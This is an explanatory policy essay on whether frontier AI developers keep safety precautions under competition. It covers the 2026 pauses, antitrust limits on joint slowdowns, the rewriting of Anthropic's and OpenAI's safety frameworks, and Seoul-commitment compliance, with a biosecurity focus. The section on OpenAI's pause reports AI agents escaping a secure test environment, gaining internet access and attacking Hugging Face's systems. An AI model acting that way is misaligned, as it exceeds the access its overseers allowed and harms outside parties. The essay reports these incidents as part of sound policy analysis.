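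Customers expect a steady supply of better models, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid delays. Anthropic released three versions of its leading public model, Claude Fable, between June and November 2026. The first version broadly blocked biology requests. Anthropic gave up a small group of customers and kept its release date, as one would expect of a competitive company.

Employees feel the pressure as well. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it deliberately. Signatories might exaggerate the pressure to get the policy they want, but they were publicly admitting that they didn't trust their own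 employers to slow down alone. Without such means, an earlier appeal failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

### The pauses of 2026

Two companies have since stopped some of their most valuable work, which is the best evidence that precautions can survive competition.

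OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. It was the second such halt in about a month. Fortune's headline of September 26 described AI agents escaping a secure test environment "again". OpenAI restarted only after cutting off live internet access for its frontier training. Losing eleven days matters when rivals are a few months away. But the company was responding to a failure that had already happened, soon after a widely reported incident in which its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so it would have been hard to carry on as normal. The pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its tests merely suggested that a model might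 be dangerous.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the main reasons for the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Better security for the weights is directly relevant to biological misuse.

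Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. This hold matters more for biosecurity than the delay in training, because withholding a product until its safeguards are good enough should be the hardest precaution to keep under competition. If Anthropic maintains the hold while competitors release better models, the case for self-governance will be considerably stronger. In early December, the hold had been public for less than a week, and Anthropic could still sell the models it had already released.

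The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading in a newly listed and volatile stock is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that markets always force a company to hurry.

### What one company can achieve alone

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers kept working, and most of what they learn in the meantime will go into the delayed AI model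 when training starts.

The estimate depends on a speculative model of how AI progress speeds up, and it measures only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Still, the estimate suggests that a company can make what feels like a large sacrifice and give the rest of the world very little extra time.

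Anthropic's other experiment supports the same conclusion. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

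The gap between what Anthropic does and what it wants the law to require is more telling. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company in the position of A or B in the table would also take a small precaution alone and a much larger one if its rivals had to take it too. Felstead quotes Anthropic's explanation that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs.

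Against biological misuse, precautions taken by one developer alone work somewhat better than these forecasts suggest. A filter on Claude may still stop an amateur who doesn't think to try another model, and a release hold keeps the most capable model out of reach while the hold lasts. But if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker filters a few months later, the hold only delays access by those few months.

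### Why the companies can't simply agree

A and B could escape the dilemma by promising each other that both will adopt the safeguard. Anthropic has more or less offered this, since it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. In the United States, though, such an agreement could be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did weigh benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. When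 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a formal agreement. The features that would make the scheme effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

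The companies had worried about this for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

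On September 18, less than a week after the essay came out, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The subscribers argue that this makes paid subscriptions worth less, and they want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

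The suit may fail, since public statements that everyone should slow down are not obviously an agreement to do so. But it shows companies' lawyers that a chief executive merely proposing cooperation can lead to a lawsuit, and years of litigation are expensive even for the winner.

An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

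These critics have a point, because companies that agree to release fewer products can also charge more for them. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

Antitrust law is also a narrower obstacle than the argument over the waiver makes it seem. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. Sharing methods for testing biological filters, or writing a common standard for them, does not restrict any company's output and should carry much less legal risk than a joint pause. The risk is greatest when companies agree to hold models back, which is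 also when each company most needs to know that its rivals will do the same.

A statute would mostly remove the problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop work on a model that passed a dangerous threshold, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy, although he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. The subscribers who are suing object only to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a statute or to a company slowing down on its own.

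## How developers have rewritten their own commitments

A developer that finds a promised precaution too expensive can usually change the promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic revised its safety framework, the RSP, eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Anyone judging whether a precaution will last therefore needs to know who can change the promise, when, and with how much notice.

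Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, propose changes to the policy. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help hold itself to account. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) requires the company to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and log the differences. The public may therefore get no notice, and no regulator can object before a change takes effect. Governments can change their rules just as abruptly. President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty for AI developers on his first day in office.

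### How to compare two versions

A legislator's analyst can compare two versions of a framework without any technical training:

1. List every promise in the old version. Few of them contain the word "must", so look for "will", "require" and "commit", and set aside softer words such as "aim", "expect" and "strive".
2. Find each promise in the new version. It may be unchanged, narrower, dependent on what other companies do, or gone. Check definitions and footnotes too, because a new definition can shrink a promise whose own wording stays the same.
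3. Compare the date of the change with the date of the developer's next major model. If a company loosens a requirement years before it would apply, it has probably just changed its mind about the policy. If it does so a week before a launch, it may have been about to miss the requirement.
4. Find out whether the safeguards changed as well as the text.

Anthropic makes it fairly easy to track changes to its commitments. It keeps old versions online with a summary of most changes, and it adds a marked-up copy for several minor revisions. But it lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, so an analyst has to compare that text with the previous version directly.

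### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Some frameworks contain permission to loosen them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 15, 2025, the company could lower the safeguards it required if another developer produced a model with High or Critical capability and did not protect it comparably. (Critical is the level above High.) OpenAI had to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, and three conditions applied:

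- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

These are real limits, and having to announce the change would discourage OpenAI from making it. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition about overall risk, which is easiest to meet when the rival's safeguards are weakest. Once an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own filters prevent very little. The condition about staying ahead of the rival is also weak in that case, since almost any filter is more protective than none. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

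The same version contained a much stricter promise. If a model reached Critical capability, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so even in April 2025 nobody could count on the promise still being in force when it was needed.

None of this weakened OpenAI's biological safeguards at the time. Three months later the company added new ones for ChatGPT Agent. The April version also measured biological help against the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, but it kept biology among the three areas it tracked most closely.

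### Anthropic's changes before its first declaration

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 of its policy, published at the same time, extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six. The company had also failed to design its tests in one area to establish a required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed tests and the science was too immature for precise margins. A company that relaxes rules it has just failed to meet deserves some suspicion, but these failures were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily.

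The same revision added a requirement that Anthropic show a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Seven months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because of that requirement. So although the revision looks like a loosening in several places, it probably did more for biosecurity than any later one.

Version 2.1, of March 31, 2025, is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. In the log for version 2.1, the company said it would no longer commit to defining the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds do not naturally come in neat levels. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 less than two months later, critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise. The company replied that the 2023 text was out of date, that it did have capability thresholds for the next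 level, and that Opus 4 had not reached them.

Anthropic was right about the thresholds, but it had not settled which safeguards ASL-4 would require, and in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". This matters because a company that writes its requirements before it has a finished model has less reason to make them easy. Anthropic also gave poor notice of the change. Its web page on policy updates mentions a new commitment to re-examine the thresholds periodically, but readers have to open the policy document to learn about the dropped commitment.

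Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. It changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's influence. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the model.

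Critics replied that the exemption seemed to cover anyone with access to the systems that process the weights, possibly a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may also be more vulnerable to outside attackers. The timing also suggested that Anthropic might have failed its own standard without the change. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have failed, since the company may have met the old standard with temporary measures.

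Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gives some support to this suspicion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that people disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard included stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. He thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, one of its main new controls. The revision therefore probably left actual safeguards in place while removing a standard that the company might otherwise have publicly failed to meet.

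### The end of the promise to pause

The biggest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

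| Before February 2026 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause training or hold back a model if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards to models that could help novices make known weapons | Maintain or improve those safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Meet a stricter security standard at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
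| Show that a model is well below a threshold, or add safeguards | No equivalent |
| Publish key information from reports on capabilities and safeguards | Publish Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

The two situations are narrow. Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their protections. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now identifies by how much they could speed up AI research. A model that was extremely helpful to a weapons project but no better at AI research would trigger neither promise.

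The new requirement for outside review has the same limit. A Risk Report explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it considers the risk worth taking. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed a lot of important information from the public version. A legislator worried about biological weapons therefore can't assume that outside review will cover them.

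The old promise was also weaker than it sounded because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, it always came with an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate. The new policy starts with looser requirements, which competitors' behaviour can tighten.

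### Whether a promise its author can withdraw is worth anything

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky adds that the higher requirements were unworkable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. A pause might have been worth it if it had persuaded governments to act. But he expected Anthropic to stay in the zone of ambiguity for a long time, and thought that a company that paused there would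 seem to be raising a false alarm.

The old policy also put Anthropic's testers under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a danger threshold whenever announcing that it had would force the company to stop work. This is a good argument against the old policy, but it applies equally to any law that lets developers assess their own models.

The simplest argument for dropping the promise is honesty. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option to a promise the company would not keep. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to see the Risk Reports and the roadmap as valuable. They still worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return.

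The critics mostly do not want Anthropic to follow a bad rule just because it wrote it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he objected that Anthropic had benefited from people believing the policy. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that only someone who had not read the policy could doubt it.

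Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He also writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. So when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and outsiders praised it for keeping its word, one of the people working most closely on the policy was already arguing that the company should promise less.

A promise that a company can withdraw may still get its departments to work together, so Mowshowitz goes a little too far when he concludes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic staff had to build the ASL-3 filters into the company's products, keep them cheap enough to run, deal with annoyed customers, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to use the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and he believes the company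 would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the RSP.

A legislator needs to know what the company will do when the precaution becomes much more expensive, and a promise the company can withdraw is weak evidence of that. Such a promise restrains the company roughly as much as the embarrassment of dropping it would. In February 2026 Anthropic accepted that embarrassment, including a *Wall Street Journal* headline about the company dialling back its safety commitments, even though no model had yet forced the choice.

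Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had put new general releases on hold, which could qualify if the hold lasts. That would be good evidence about the people now running Anthropic, but it would not restore the old commitment, because the company chose the hold and can end it whenever it likes.

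Anthropic comes close to conceding the critics' main point in its own policy. Version 3.0 recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund thought that, by this logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Four months later, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

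### Revisions since February 2026

Most of the later changes to Anthropic's policy are small, and some tighten it while others loosen it. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, also in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This partly closes the gap for biology, since the trust can request a review regardless of the model's other abilities. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed something from a public report. It also let Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

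Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. From May 26, a model had to be able to "functionally substitute for" the rare specialists such a project would otherwise need, but the weapons only had to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

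Lowering the scale of the disaster makes the threshold easier to reach, but changing the kind of help makes it harder, because a model can be very useful to a team of experts without replacing the world-class specialist they lack. Anthropic explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". It mentioned the change again in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

Within weeks of the change, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, and its view of what that model could do for well-resourced attackers was close to the February wording. Mythos 5 still might not have crossed the old threshold, which also required the weapons to be much worse than COVID-19. Crossing it would have had limited practical effect, because Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, already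 blocked most biology requests at launch. But an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it was badly worded or because a model it was about to release might cross it.

Google DeepMind also revised its standard between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro, which did not, so the two results are not directly comparable. The company kept its biological safeguards, so the revision did not reduce protection at the time. But changing a threshold can matter more than changing a safeguard, because a company has to apply the safeguards it promised only if it finds its model dangerous.

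Other revisions have made promises stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases, arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough. It also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Its April 2025 framework had required safeguards against biological misuse of a model rated High only before the company offered it to outsiders. Internal use is a real gap, as Anthropic's trouble with its contractors showed. But OpenAI made these changes after losing control of a research model's internet access, not because it had learned anything about biological weapons.

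Anthropic has also met at least one goal that it had explicitly refused to make binding. Its first roadmap, in February, set a target of January 1, 2027 for an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounty programmes it ran between April and September. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the work probably improved its filters, and the company did not need a pause clause to do it.

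### What biosecurity lost

No developer is known to have switched off a biological filter as a result of these revisions. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters have stayed in use since May 2025, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 did not lower any existing protection. The new text is slightly firmer on the threat that worried developers in 2025, a novice trying to make a known weapon, because Anthropic now promises to keep the filters whatever its competitors do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept biology in their frameworks while dropping or downgrading other dangers.

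The losses concern future models. One is a commitment to protect model weights from theft by governments. For models at the threshold for new kinds of weapons, Anthropic still thinks the industry should have security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which aims to stop thieves with the resources of a state, but it no longer promises to reach that level unilaterally. This matters for biological risk because a stolen model would run without the developer's filters. The old policy never fully defined the standard, and Anthropic might not have met it, but the policy gave the security team a requirement that the company could only have dropped publicly.

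Anthropic also dropped the rule under which it added safeguards to Opus 4, which required them when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 includes this rule. Anthropic promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but it does not promise to treat an unclear answer as a yes. A law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks would not restore the rule, because it would hold Anthropic only to the text in force.

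So far Anthropic has mostly remained cautious without the old rule. But the rule matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was on whether Mythos 5 had reached the higher biological threshold. The old rule might well have obliged the company to add the next level of safeguards after such an unclear result, while the new policy lets it choose whether to add them.

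## Which developers kept their promises, and which made none

Critics can compare Anthropic's current promises with earlier versions, but some developers of capable models have never published a safety framework. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can use those developers' models instead.

### Why the least protected model matters most

For many harms from AI, the average behaviour of developers is a fair guide to the damage. If chatbots sometimes give vulnerable people bad advice, and developers with 90% of the users fix the problem, most of the harm goes away, because the remaining users did not choose their chatbot for its bad advice. However, someone planning a biological attack will look for a model that is both capable and willing to help.

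Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers offer equally capable models, and that nine of them stop 95% of dangerous projects while the tenth stops 5%. An attacker who chooses a developer at random has an 86% chance of being stopped, but one who knows which developer is weakest has only a 5% chance. If half of all attackers know this and the rest choose at random, the ten developers together stop 45.5% of projects. Better filters at the nine careful developers, stopping 99% instead of 95%, would raise that total only to 47.3%. A filter that stopped half of projects at the tenth would raise it to about 70%.

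An attacker can also try a second model after the first one refuses, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did automatically.

A badly protected model matters only if it is capable enough to help someone cause harm, so the coverage test depends on capability as well as safeguards. The Seoul commitments are the widest promise developers have made, and two of the best-known signatories have faced accusations of breaking them.

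### Google and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it "experimental". Within days it had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. It published a model card with a brief section on safety on April 16, and a longer version with the results of specific tests on April 28. The longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

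On August 29, in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the commitments. They objected that Google had released a model to the public before publishing any safety report, and would not say whether a government had tested it. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

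Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI. But it told TIME that AISI had received this model only after the release. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had explained the missing report in April. She said Google had already run safety tests, and that an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback before the production launch, when the company would publish the model card.

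The parliamentarians have a much stronger case on the meaning of "release", because a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users is not a limited trial. It is less clear that Google broke its word. Clause I of the commitments requires a company to assess a model before deploying it. Google says it did, and its critics have not shown otherwise. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of Clause I.

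Google's position is weakest on clause VIII, under which companies explain how governments take part in assessing their models, if they do. Fortune (2025) asked Google about government testing in April and got no answer. Under the clause, Google could have replied that no government had tested the model before release. Google gave roughly that answer in August, five months after the launch.

PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the letter is not evidence that Google behaved worse than others. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and argued that it was "not a frontier model". This argument was reasonable, since OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Still, a company that decides for itself what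 counts as "frontier" and "release" can narrow its promise a good deal without breaking it.

### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed at Seoul. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until May 10 to finish it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it had missed the date, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

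xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a report existed (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). A researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the omission "reckless".

The missing documents, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), are both dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. The delay mattered because xAI had meanwhile dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. If xAI had adopted the draft in May as planned, it would have launched a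 model that exceeded its own thresholds.

That comparison concerns hacking, not biology. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the final framework does very little to reduce risk, but its main criticism is about models with bad goals, and it treats the weak measures against misuse as less important. For biosecurity, better evidence comes from Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers. Its testers found the model less aligned than other models it offers this way, with lower scores on safety and resistance to jailbreaks. This evidence is better because Microsoft tested the model rather than reading a policy, and had a commercial reason to judge the model favorably.

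xAI's disclosures have since become more regular. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, the company states that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the company, which SpaceX had bought by then, launched its next model on July 9, 2026 without a model card. If so, it later filled the gap, because SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards.

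A reluctant signatory therefore moved towards the industry's normal practice. Defenders of voluntary promises can attribute this to public criticism, and sceptics to California's statute. The timing fits both explanations, since the August documents followed a summer of bad press and the December framework was written with the statute in mind.

### Who signed and who published

Four companies later joined the sixteen that had signed in Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The easiest part of their promise to check was the safety framework, due by the French summit in February 2025. Just after that summit, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept their promises.

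By late 2025 the twenty signatories had divided as follows, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

- Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
- IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately.

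None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a frontier safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the failure is not specific to China, counting eight signatories without a policy, five of them from other countries.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still records no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Two other important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments and have no framework either. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to EU officials.

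### What the scorecards measure

Publishing a framework is easy, so several groups have tried to grade what companies promise and what they do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined older promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

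Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the twelve published Seoul frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts award the grades, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Scorecard | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
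|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai (fifth of nine), D− | Mistral, F |

These scores measure different things. Anthropic's 34% means that its written policy covers about a third of what SaferAI would expect from a mature, dangerous industry, not that Anthropic keeps a third of its promises. SaferAI scored a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A company that copied the best provision from every competitor would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a lot by using provisions that already exist.

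Critics usually say such scorecards grade documents more than conduct, and Stelling and colleagues accept this about their own. They take each framework at face value, so they may overrate a company that does much less than it promises and underrate one that takes precautions it hasn't written down. Their example is xAI, which promised to share test results and then launched Grok 4 without doing so. xAI still scored 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, partly because its framework describes concrete threat scenarios.

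The scores in Wang and colleagues' study are similarly hard to interpret, most obviously for the security of model weights. The average score there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Some of them may have excellent security but withhold details that could help thieves. Others, such as Apple, had signed the commitments only months before evidence collection ended. A legislator worried about model theft therefore learns very little from the score.

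Besides documents, the Future of Life Institute's experts considered safety benchmarks, reported incidents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. But the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That outlook might well make all the grades harsher, but it does not obviously explain how the companies rank.

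The scorecards are also less independent than they look. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it graded frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it then ranked third.

With those reservations, the gap between the highest and lowest scorers is large on every scorecard. The six companies that scored highest on the White House promises were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so companies that make one voluntary commitment tend to make others. This is good news about those six, but the lowest scorers matter more for biological misuse.

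### Developers that publish their weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have published the weights of capable models. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave all four an F for risk assessment, a category that includes tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials and access for outside testers before release. An F means that the public has hardly any evidence of whether a developer's models are dangerous, which is a failure of detection as well as coverage.

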